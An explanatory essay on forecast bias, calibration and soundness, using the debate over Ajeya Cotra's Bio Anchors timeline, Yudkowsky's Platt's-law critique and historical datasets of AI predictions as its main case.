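# Whether forecasts that match a known past bias can still be valid estimates

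## What it means for a forecast to be biased, sound or lucky

Some kinds of forecast have missed in the same direction for decades. Forecasts of human-level AI are the best-known example. Researchers have been predicting dates for it since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Eventually someone uses a new method and gets the same answer as the people who were wrong. How much, if at all, should the old misses count against the new forecast? The same problem comes up in economics, climate science, energy and public works, but people have debated it most fully over AI.

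Much of that argument concerns a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and when someone could afford that much. Her median was 2050, thirty years away. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a near-synonym for human-level AI), Yudkowsky (2021) pointed out that this matched the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that every AI forecaster, in every year, gives a figure of thirty years. In the essay, which is a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the match could be a coincidence, since its staff could have used a "completely valid method" that happened to give 2050.

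Whether that reply works depends on what "valid" means. The word has at least three meanings, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Error, bias and scatter

A *date forecast* predicts when an event will happen, either as a year or as a probability for each year. Its *horizon* is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine-made science would come in 1978, a horizon of 16 years. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in "c. 1994 ± 10", a horizon of 24 years. Both forecasts appear in Muehlhauser's (2016) collection, for which he tracked down the original sources of many early AI predictions for Open Philanthropy.

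*Error* is the forecast minus the outcome. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, so by 1967 at the latest. If we count the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997 as the outcome, the error is 1967 − 1997 = −30 years. A negative error means the forecast date was too early. Good's 1978 date was at least 38 years too early, because the event he forecast had not happened when Muehlhauser was writing in 2016.

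Forecasters mean different things when they name a year, but the arithmetic assumes they all mean the same thing. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that some people name the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while others name the year by which it seems almost certain. Someone who names the year by which they are 90% sure the event will have happened should expect it to come sooner nine times out of ten. Their errors will be mostly positive even though nothing is wrong with their forecasts. The cleanest reading of a year given without a probability is the median, the year by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50%.

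*Bias* is the average error of a kind of forecast, and *scatter* is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose five forecasts have errors of −12, −9, −10, −11 and −8 years. The bias is −10 and the scatter is small. Another five have errors of −30, +25, −10, +20 and −5. Their bias is zero, but their average miss, ignoring direction, is 18 years, compared with 10 for the first group. A reader who knows the first group's bias can add ten years to each of its dates, which cuts the average miss to a little over one year. No single adjustment would do much for the second group.

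### Calibration and the Brier score

Probability forecasts are judged by their *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of twenty events is well calibrated at that level if fourteen happen, and overconfident if only eight do. Cotra's median amounts to a 50% probability of "transformative AI by 2050". That forecast alone isn't enough to judge calibration, because either outcome is consistent with a 50% probability.

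The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a measure that forecasters couldn't game by stating probabilities they didn't believe. In his example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 over a run in which it rained three times. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and put 30% on rain every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added up the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are double the modern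 ones.

That imaginary second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since every forecast is 30% and it rains 30% of the time. But the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier warned that a good match between stated and observed probabilities doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. He also described the opposite case, a longer series of 85 rain forecasts in which the stated probabilities seemed to rise and fall with the frequency of rain, but the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

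The missing property has a name in weather forecasting. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines *resolution* as the ability of forecasts to sort events into groups that turn out differently, and adds that forecasts can have it even when they are wrong. An example from the forecasting specialist Stephan Kolassa puts numbers on this. In a set of 64 probability forecasts, 30 of the events happened. The events at 0% happened a quarter of the time, which is embarrassing, and one of the eight at 100% failed to happen. But the forecasts clearly separated likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score of 0.199 breaks down, up to rounding, as

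0.249 (uncertainty) + 0.012 (miscalibration) − 0.061 (resolution).

The first term is the score anyone would get by forecasting the overall frequency, 47%, every time. Poor calibration made the forecaster's score slightly worse, but telling the cases apart improved it by five times as much.

### Three things that "valid" can mean

In the simplest sense, a forecast is valid if it turns out *accurate*, meaning the event happens at or near the time the forecaster predicted. Nobody can check this before then.

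A *sound forecast* comes from a method that would have given a different answer had the relevant facts been different. It isn't enough for the answers to vary. Someone who picks years by throwing dice gives a new answer each time, but the dice would have fallen the same way whether AI was easy or nearly impossible to build.

Finally, a forecast can be *informative*, meaning the listener can learn something from it about when the event will happen. This depends partly on the listener. A sound forecast adds nothing for someone who has already done the same calculation and may mislead someone who doesn't know how to read it.

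In meteorology, Murphy (1993) drew a related distinction in *What is a good forecast?* between consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody decide). His consistency is closer to honesty than to soundness, since a forecaster can sincerely report a judgement that has no basis. But the difference between quality and value is the same as that between accurate and informative, and CAWCR gives examples in each direction. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will almost certainly be accurate but is of little use to anyone. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet can still be very valuable to whoever writes the public forecast.

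### Two clocks

A clock that is always ten minutes fast is more useful than one that stopped at noon, even though the stopped clock is exactly right twice a day and the fast one never is. Anyone who knows about the error can subtract ten minutes to get the correct time.

In *The Two Clocks*, Lewis Carroll jokes that a stopped clock is better than one that loses a minute a day, because the stopped clock is right twice a day, while the other has to lose 720 minutes before it is right again, which takes about two years. To a reader who objects that a clock is no use if you can't tell when it is right, he replies that if the clock stopped at eight, you need only watch it, and the moment it is right it will be eight o'clock. This advice is useless because you would need a second clock to spot that moment.

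In *stopped clock is never right*, the computer scientist Susan Stepney (2012) argues that reading a clock is the last step of a computation, and that the reader can change that step. At a conference in Toulouse in 1999, her watch was stuck on UK time, an hour behind, so she read the dial and added an hour. Even a watch that loses a minute every hour is usable if the owner adds back a growing number of minutes. No such rule exists for a stopped clock, because the reader would have to get the whole answer from another clock.

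Stepney concludes that the stopped clock is never right, "not even coincidentally". That is a stricter use of "right" than accuracy. It seems simpler to grant that the stopped clock is accurate at noon and to deny that it is ever sound or informative about the time. The fast clock is sound, always inaccurate, and fully informative to anyone who knows to take off ten minutes. (A guest who doesn't know will be ten minutes out.)

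Judged by bias alone, meaning the average error, the stopped clock wrongly ranks above the fast one. The fast clock has a bias of +10 minutes. The stopped clock's errors average zero because they are spread evenly from six hours slow to six hours fast over a full turn of the dial.

Each clock stands for a way in which forecasts can go wrong. A *constant offset* is a bias in which forecasts follow the truth but miss by about the same amount each time, so that one can subtract the amount. A *fixed answer* is a bias in which the forecast is the same whatever the truth, so that it carries no information. In a short record they can look alike. Suppose two forecasters each estimate the wait for three inventions, which in fact arrive after 20, 40 and 60 years:

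| True wait (years) | Constant offset: forecast | Error | Fixed answer: forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −10 | 30 | +10 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 | 30 | −10 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 | 30 | −30 |
| Average | | −10 | | −10 |

Both forecasters have a bias of −10 years. Adding ten years to every forecast makes the first forecaster exactly right each time. The second forecaster's answer becomes 40 years each time, which is twenty years too long for the first invention, right for the second and twenty years too short for the third. The second forecaster's bias was real, but it depended on which inventions happened to be in the record, so it wouldn't help correct a forecast for a fourth.

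Platt's rule describes AI forecasts with a fixed horizon, so the predicted year moves later as time passes. Someone who always answers "thirty years" names 2023 in 1993 and 2050 in 2020. If the event comes in year T, a forecast from year t has an error of t + 30 − T, which rises by one year each year. With T = 2040 as an arbitrary example, the 1990 forecast is 20 years too early, the 2010 forecast is exactly right, and the 2038 forecast is 28 years too late. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. A fixed answer therefore produces a string of forecasts that are all too early while the event is still far off, so such a string doesn't mean that the next forecast will be too early as well.

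How a listener should treat a new forecast of the same kind depends on which error the old forecasters were making. If their dates were off by a constant amount, the new forecast is useful, and the listener should shift its date by that amount. If they gave a fixed answer regardless of the evidence, the new forecast provides no information about AI, and the listener should go back to whatever they believed before hearing it. They shouldn't conclude that the forecast is false, because a fixed answer can still happen to be right.

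### Lucky forecasts

A *lucky forecast* is accurate but comes from a method that would have produced the same forecast had the outcome been different. The 2010 answer of "thirty years" would be one if AI did arrive in 2040. The accurate forecast for the second invention after the correction is another. Telling a lucky forecast from a sound one that came true requires a longer record or a look at how the forecaster got the answer.

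Soundness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, and Cotra's report may turn out to be an example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from early 2026, most of her premises held up, but her date now seems about twenty years too late. This verdict is itself partly a forecast, since the event hasn't happened. The main problem was her assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of computing about 30% more effective per year, when the measured figure was nearer 200%. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to her model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030, so the model doesn't give the same date regardless of its inputs.

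That doesn't quite show the forecast is sound, because somebody has to choose the inputs. In the dialogue, when the imaginary Open Philanthropy mentions its assumption about algorithms, Yudkowsky answers that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter let the model arrive so neatly at thirty years. If forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the result looks reasonable, and thirty years is what looks reasonable to them, the forecast as a whole doesn't respond to the facts, even though the equations do. A test of soundness therefore has to cover the forecasters' choices as well as the model. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that Cotra adjusted her inputs this way, and she acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on and that it left "massive room for judgment".

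Parts of a forecast can also work because of luck. Cotra averaged several very different guesses at how much computing power transformative AI would need. Astral Codex Ten finds that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, leaving the average close to the most plausible one. The article leaves open whether this was good luck or averaging working as intended.

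## The argument that matching a past error discredits a forecast

Yudkowsky doubted Cotra's forecast of 2050 partly because so many earlier forecasters had also predicted a date thirty years away, and partly because her method gave her a lot of freedom in choosing inputs. Knowing how she got the date helps in judging either complaint.

### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra's report, usually called Bio Anchors, treats computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this as replacing a vague question about when AI will arrive with one about something measurable. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, sets out the steps. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Cotra assumed that an AI of similar ability would need ten times as many. She then made six estimates of the operations needed to train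 one. Three extrapolated from existing neural networks and came to 10³⁰, 10³³ or 10³⁶, depending on whether the AI would have to work at a task for minutes, hours or years before getting feedback on its performance. The other three came from biology: the operations a brain performs while a person grows up (10²⁴), a figure scaled up from the size of the human genome (10³³), and the operations all animal brains performed over the course of evolution (10⁴¹). Cotra weighted the six by how plausible she found them. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, and that the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the budget for one training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year the budget covers the cost of training it.

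The result was a probability for each year, and accounts of its median differ slightly. Alexander gives 2052, and the later look back in Astral Codex Ten gives 2053. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives her report's median as about 2050 and a roughly 15% chance by 2036. The distribution was wide, running from 10% by 2031 to almost 80% by 2100 in Alexander's account.

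Yudkowsky was right that the method left room for discretion. On Cotra's assumptions, the amount of training a project can afford grows about two and a half times a year, so making the requirement a thousand times larger delays AI by about eight years. Her lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which corresponds to more than forty years. The biology alone therefore couldn't settle the date, which depended heavily on how she weighted the estimates. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many of her inputs weren't "pinned down well". Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, summarised her work for general readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). He called hers the most informative forecast he knew of, but conceded that the number of assumptions made it less reliable.

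### Yudkowsky's attack

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cited Platt's law in a 1993 speech for NASA. In the abstract, he wrote that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a forecast that fits the law neatly. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky guesses that Vinge chose the number deliberately, as a joke at his own expense. Yudkowsky takes more seriously the range Vinge gave later in the speech, 2005 to 2030.

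Yudkowsky published the dialogue in December 2021 and wrote all the parts himself, including those of Open Philanthropy and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who appears first. The real Moravec had forecast human-level AI for around 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated from research on the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, then extended a trend in computer hardware to predict when a supercomputer would match it. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, very close to his prediction, but human-level AI didn't follow.

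Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first of these. Yudkowsky points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts. He thinks Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

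The dialogue turns to thirty years only after this. The imaginary Open Philanthropy argues that a valid method could have happened to give 2050. This implies that the method would have given 2050 in whatever year someone tried it, and that it was first written up in 2020 by coincidence. Someone using it in 1988 would have forecast a wait of 62 years, far from the thirty years in Platt's law. A reader could therefore test this defence by running the method on old data.

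Yudkowsky's character answers that people keep trying this and it has never worked, but he doesn't test it. The real Open Philanthropy took no part in the exchange, so it may have had a better answer. Yudkowsky partly admits this. When his opponents claim that their model fits the past well, he asks how, then replaces their explanation with a note that he can't predict what they would say.

Yudkowsky also narrows his attack with a concession. His imaginary Open Philanthropy complains that he can't call its estimate worthless and also say it is too late. He grants that the complaint has some merit, and separates his claim that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive from his claim, based on his own model, that AGI will come sooner than Cotra thinks. Alexander notes that the second claim is odd alongside an argument from past errors. The failed forecasts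 were too early, so anyone who expected the same error again would move Cotra's date later. Yudkowsky moved it earlier, so his reason can't have been the match with Platt's law.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never lists his premises. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Past forecasts of human-level AI clustered at about thirty years.
2. Those forecasts were wrong.
3. They clustered because thirty years sounds reasonable to forecasters, whatever the evidence.
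4. Cotra's forecast is in the cluster.
5. So her thirty years probably has the same cause.

Karnofsky responded to most of this argument in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how closely forecasters had followed Platt's law, and that a trend line through the past forecasts would be some distance from it. Moravec, for example, gave a horizon of 22 years.

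Karnofsky also thought the match with Cotra was loose. His own median after reading her report was forty years away, and several people he knew had used the same analysis to reach fifteen years or less. He concluded that the method doesn't automatically produce thirty years. He was right, but the spread also supports Yudkowsky's argument. If a careful reader can reach either fifteen years or forty, the estimate depends largely on the reader, and someone comfortable with thirty years could have settled there. Karnofsky suggested a milder complaint, that it is suspicious for Cotra's answer to fall in the same "few decades" that forecasters have long favoured.

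Karnofsky's reply to the milder complaint was that "a few decades" may have been a good answer. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the true wait was 40 years in 2000, 30 in 2010 and 20 in 2020, and a forecaster who said "a few decades" each time did well. Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to Moravec, whose forecast he gives as 2010 to 2020, which would be 20 to 30 years too early if AI arrives in 2040. But the relevant comparison is with the ordinary view in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about, and anyone who acted on that view would have been further off. Karnofsky called Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody yet had a plan for building.

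This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky, because he expected AI sooner than Karnofsky did, and an earlier arrival would make Moravec's forecast more accurate. It is weaker as a general defence, because calling Moravec's date good requires assuming roughly when AI will arrive, which is the point in dispute. If AI arrives around 2060, Karnofsky's own median at the time, Moravec was 40 to 50 years too early, which is impressive only by a generous standard. Karnofsky's position has since grown stronger, because by early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, most of the discussion had settled on dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

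Moravec's date could be good while his reasoning was bad. He expected human-level AI to arrive once supercomputers could match the brain, and by his estimate they did in 2008, without producing it. Karnofsky argued that if AI arrives when Yudkowsky expects, people should be noticeably more confident that Moravec was on to something. Perhaps they should be a little more confident, but his inference from hardware to AI would already have failed by then.

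### Did thirty years come from psychology?

The claim that the cluster comes from psychology has the least evidence. Yudkowsky asserts that thirty years is what ends up sounding reasonable to would-be forecasters, but he doesn't test this against any other explanation. Forecasters can also agree for good reasons. Alexander noticed that four of Cotra's six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050, that the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and that a survey of 352 AI experts had produced 2062. The agreement alone doesn't show whether different methods were converging on the truth or everybody was adjusting their numbers until they got an answer they found acceptable.

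A cruder mechanism, the choice of author, could also produce a biased forecast. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a post that takes Yudkowsky's side, argues that any bureaucracy can commission a long report full of equations, and will somehow end up giving the job to someone who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock it. On this account, the bias comes from who gets the job, so checking the author's honesty wouldn't reveal it. This would explain a forecast close to whatever the commissioner already believed, but not a forecast of thirty years in particular, because what shocks an institution changes over time and differs between institutions. Yudkowsky made a similar charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), where he complained that Open Philanthropy had arrived at its dates invalidly and then used them to guide its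 funding.

Cotra's later forecast is some evidence against the idea that she was giving a fixed answer of thirty years. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, which was 18 years away, whereas a fixed thirty-year answer would have put it at 2052. Her reasons were about AI. For example, she had come to think that automating AI research, which is easier than automating nearly everything a remote worker does, would be enough to transform the world. But people around her were also shortening their forecasts, so a forecaster who simply followed them would have moved too.

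### What the match is evidence of

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who admired Cotra's model, offered a narrower reading of Yudkowsky's argument. On this reading, the model had so many free parameters that it could have produced a wide range of dates, so something other than the model must have determined the thirty-year estimate. Platt's law suggests that unconscious bias guided Cotra's choice of inputs. If forecasters typically said ten years, or sixty, there would be much less reason to suspect this of her estimate.

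Alexander uses a joke to show how little bias it would take. He imagines a Victorian who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The Victorian reasons that the moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the moon should be able to as well. Ships passed 100 metres in 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, a doubling time of 15 years, but he suspects that the latest ship is unusually large and raises the doubling time to 18 years. By his poor estimate of the moon's size, ships still need to become 1,750 times longer, which takes about 10.8 doublings and gives a date of 2052. Alexander admits that he chose the numbers to get this date. A doubling time of 15 years would have given 2020, so one defensible adjustment moved the forecast by 32 years.

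Another participant in the discussion objected to Kokotajlo's reading, saying that removing Platt's law from the dialogue would change none of Yudkowsky's real arguments. The dialogue is about 20,000 words long and mentions Platt six times. The remark about adjustable parameters is plainly a joke, since Yudkowsky has his opponents rebuke him for it and then moves on to a different explanation. He argues that nobody can use biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive, and that would be just as true if no one had ever forecast that AI was thirty years away.

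The critic seems right about the main argument. Whether 10³³ operations has anything to do with the first AGI is a question about AI, and the habits of past forecasters don't bear on it. But Yudkowsky also says that part of his indignation comes from seeing Platt's law still holding in 2020, so he evidently thought the match meant something. Kokotajlo's version best explains what it could mean, by treating the match as evidence about how the inputs got their values.

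### Judging a belief by where it came from

This argument can look like the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where the belief in it came from. Suppose a man believes that his bus leaves at 9:10 because he dreamt it. We would be wrong to conclude from this that the bus doesn't leave at 9:10. If the timetable lists a 9:10 departure, the man is right even though his belief came from a dream.

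If there is no timetable, though, and a friend believes there is a 9:10 bus only because the man told him so, learning about the dream should remove his reason for believing it. The origin of a belief matters when other people are relying on the person who holds it, and it matters less as they get other ways to check.

Yudkowsky avoids the fallacy. His character tells Moravec that AI could still arrive in 2010, even though Yudkowsky considers the argument for that date completely broken. He sums up the principle as "Reversed stupidity is not intelligence." By the same reasoning, AI could still arrive in 2050, as Cotra estimates, even if her argument for that date is flawed.

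Readers can check a date forecast only in part. In 2020 they couldn't look up when AI would arrive, but they could examine the reasoning behind Cotra's estimate of 2050, which she published with a spreadsheet whose inputs they could change. How much the forecast's match with a past error should worry a reader therefore depends on how much of that reasoning the reader can check.

### Putting numbers on the suspicion

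A hypothetical listener in 2020 has heard Cotra's forecast but knows nothing about how she made it. Before considering the match, the listener thinks the forecast is equally likely to have come from a fixed-answer process or a sound method. The fixed-answer process lands near thirty years 60% of the time, while the sound method lands there 15% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fixed answer after the match:

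(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.30 / 0.375 = 80%.

Put another way, the match is four times as likely under a fixed answer, so even odds become four to one.

The listener still needs a probability for transformative AI by 2050. Suppose it was 20% before hearing the forecast. If the method is sound, the listener adopts the forecaster's 50%, which is generous but keeps the sum simple. If the answer was fixed, the listener stays at 20%. Weighting the two gives

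0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%.

A listener who had never heard of Platt's law would still give the two processes even odds and would arrive at 35%. So the match lowers the probability by nine percentage points. That removes most of the forecast's influence, but the match can't push the probability below the 20% the listener started with.

The inputs are made up, and changing them matters. "Before" in this table means before taking the match into account:

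| Situation | Fixed answer lands near thirty | Sound method lands near thirty | Chance of a fixed answer, before → after | AI by 2050, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 15% | 50% → 80% | 35% → 26% |
| Thirty years is a likely right answer | 60% | 45% | 50% → 57% | 35% → 33% |
| The match is only to "a few decades" | 90% | 60% | 50% → 60% | 35% → 32% |
| The listener trusts the forecaster | 60% | 15% | 20% → 50% | 44% → 35% |
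| The listener distrusts the forecaster | 60% | 15% | 80% → 94% | 26% → 22% |

Much of Karnofsky's reply amounts to changing the numbers in the third column. If AI was a few decades away, sound methods would often have produced that forecast, so giving the same answer as a biased forecaster is weak evidence of bias. His remark that the match is loose has a similar effect, because counting looser matches makes a match more likely for a biased forecaster but also much more likely for a sound one.

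The calculation also shows why people who agree about the match can revise their estimates in opposite directions. A listener who starts with a 70% probability of AI by 2050, closer to Yudkowsky's outlook, would drop to 60% given even odds between the two processes, and the match would then raise the figure to 66%. Discrediting the forecast therefore lowers the estimate of someone who began at 20%, raises that of someone who began at 70%, and has no effect on that of someone who began at 50%.

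Karnofsky seems to have meant the first kind of listener. He described Bio Anchors as a tool for people who start out thinking AI is nowhere close, and he told readers with independent reasons for expecting AI soon that the report gave them no reason to change their minds.

### Looking inside the method

All these calculations assume that the listener sees only the final date. A listener who also examines how the forecaster reached that date will usually learn far more from this than from the match. Suppose the forecaster published every input before anyone worked out what date they implied, and the listener considers this twenty times as likely under a sound method as under a fixed answer. If the listener starts from even odds, this evidence lowers the chance of a fixed answer to about 5%, and the match then raises it to only 17%. For the listener who began at 20%, the match lowers the probability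 of AI by 2050 from 49% to 45%. If the evidence is instead a hundred times as likely under a sound method, the match lowers that probability by about one percentage point.

If a reader could inspect a forecast completely, its match with a past error would be no reason to trust it less. A working clock at noon looks like one that stopped at noon, but someone who has opened the back and seen the wheels turning can ignore the resemblance. Similarly, if a reader knows every input and why the forecaster chose it, the date follows by arithmetic, and the fact that other people once gave the same date adds nothing. Statisticians say that the inputs and the reasons for them "screen off" the match. Inspection can also count against the forecaster. A reader who finds an input that makes sense only as a way of reaching thirty years has reason to be suspicious even without Platt's law.

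Readers can inspect much of Bio Anchors. Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, halving every two to three years, on the grounds that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. Readers can judge that reason, but they can't tell whether she would have made the same adjustment if the forecast date had otherwise come out at 2090.

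The last step is harder still to inspect, because it is a judgement that no spreadsheet contains. Cotra's model estimates when one particular route to transformative AI becomes affordable. The real date could be earlier if somebody finds a cheaper route first, or later if data shortages or slow regulators hold things up. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra decided to treat the output as a rough central estimate, and admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in doing so. A sense of what sounds reasonable could influence a judgement like this.

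Another way to examine a forecast is to change its inputs. Alexander made five changes at once. He shifted weight from the genome estimate to the childhood one, cut the share of the economy that anyone would spend on training, lowered economic growth, sped up algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in hardware prices. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he thought was a small change. But some of his changes make the forecast date earlier and others make it later, so they partly cancelled out. Kokotajlo replaced the inputs he disagreed with in the same spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030.

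Yudkowsky later asked Kokotajlo why, if the same model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who is using it, people shouldn't just admit that the intuition comes first and they then look for parameters to fit. Kokotajlo replied that for him it had mostly gone the other way, and that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He readily agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. His answer is hard to verify, but the disagreement had become easier to examine, because he and Cotra differed over how much computation training would take, and evidence about AI bears on that question more directly than on whether thirty years sounds reasonable.

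A method can also pass this kind of inspection and still be unreliable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares Cotra's report to a back-of-the-envelope estimate. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four to five, which is tolerable. But if one guess has no connection to what it is supposed to measure, the answer can be off by any amount, and averaging in more guesses of the same kind doesn't help. The post's example is the evolution estimate, most of which is computation by nematode worms.

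The two-process calculation leaves out the possibility that a forecaster chooses inputs honestly, with no thought of the final date, and still measures the wrong things. Such a method needn't favour thirty years, so checking the forecast against Platt's law wouldn't reveal the mistake. A listener who has ruled out bias but thinks there is an even chance that the biological quantities are irrelevant should weight Cotra's 50% and their own 20% equally, which gives 35%. To improve on that estimate, they would have to work out whether computing power determines when AI arrives.

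## Whether forecasts of human-level AI really followed a fixed pattern

Platt offered his law half as a joke, so it needs checking before anyone uses it as evidence against a new forecast. Several people have tallied past forecasts and found that the most common answer was closer to twenty years than thirty, and that most forecasters gave some other answer.

### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation later renamed MIRI, had built the database by searching the literature. Most of the predictions gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that AI is impossible. That left 95 date forecasts, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year.

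He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's forecast when a source reported the views of several experts. He counted forecasts of superintelligence, and of AI slightly below human level, as forecasts of human-level AI, because there were few of either and roughly equal numbers of each. He also had to interpret loose phrases such as "within thirty years", which gives a forecast of fifteen years if it is a range starting now, but thirty if it is a deadline.

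Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert forecasts. If forecasts were spread evenly over the next 75 years, about 13% would fall in any ten-year band, so the forecasts do seem to cluster. But nearly two-thirds of them fall outside that range. Forecasts often differed by fifty years, and seven forecasters put AI after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range.

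Thirty years wasn't an especially common forecast. In an earlier post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong left out forecasts of more than 75 years and found that 40% of the rest were 15 to 25 years out and 50% were 15 to 30 years out. So only about 10% fell between 25 and 30 years, and the numbers tapered off after that. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives a median of 30 years for a slightly different version of the same data, exactly Platt's figure. The two findings are compatible because the median lies between a cluster of forecasts at around 20 years and a long tail of much longer ones.

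This affects how suspicious Cotra's thirty-year forecast should look. Suppose half of all forecasters gave fixed answers and 60% of those answers were near thirty years, as in the example of the listener who hears her forecast. Then at least 30% of all forecasts should be near thirty years. Judging by Armstrong's numbers, no more than about 20% are, even if "near" means 25 to 35 years. So either fewer forecasters gave fixed answers than the example assumes, or fewer of those answers were near thirty. Either would make her match less suspicious.

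### Do people expect AI just before they die?

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. One is that forecasters predict AI in about twenty years because that is soon enough to make their work sound important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The other is the *Maes–Garreau law*, which holds that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death.

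Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named the Maes-Garreau law in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would move their minds into computers. Each expected it to happen around the time they turned seventy, but nobody kept her data.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts they collected. Only 12 of these (22%) predicted human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait. If the law were true, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

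AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for mind uploading, which could save someone from death more directly than human-level AI could. For AI dates, the law seems safe to drop. But its failure doesn't make the career explanation true. That explanation would predict the cluster at around twenty years, but so would many others, and AI Impacts considers the evidence for it weak.

### The experts who weren't

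The most damaging claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, which suggests that knowing about AI didn't help. The claim came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. One column records how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one of its eight possible values is "expert authority", which seems to mean that the forecast relied on an expert's intuition, without further reasons. Exactly 62 forecasts have that label.

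An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions counted as an expert. Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups because they had made several forecasts and explained only some of them. Since the groups shared members, it isn't surprising that they gave similar answers. In a 2016 post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

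Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again, this time by who had made them. "AGI" here means researchers working specifically on general AI:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

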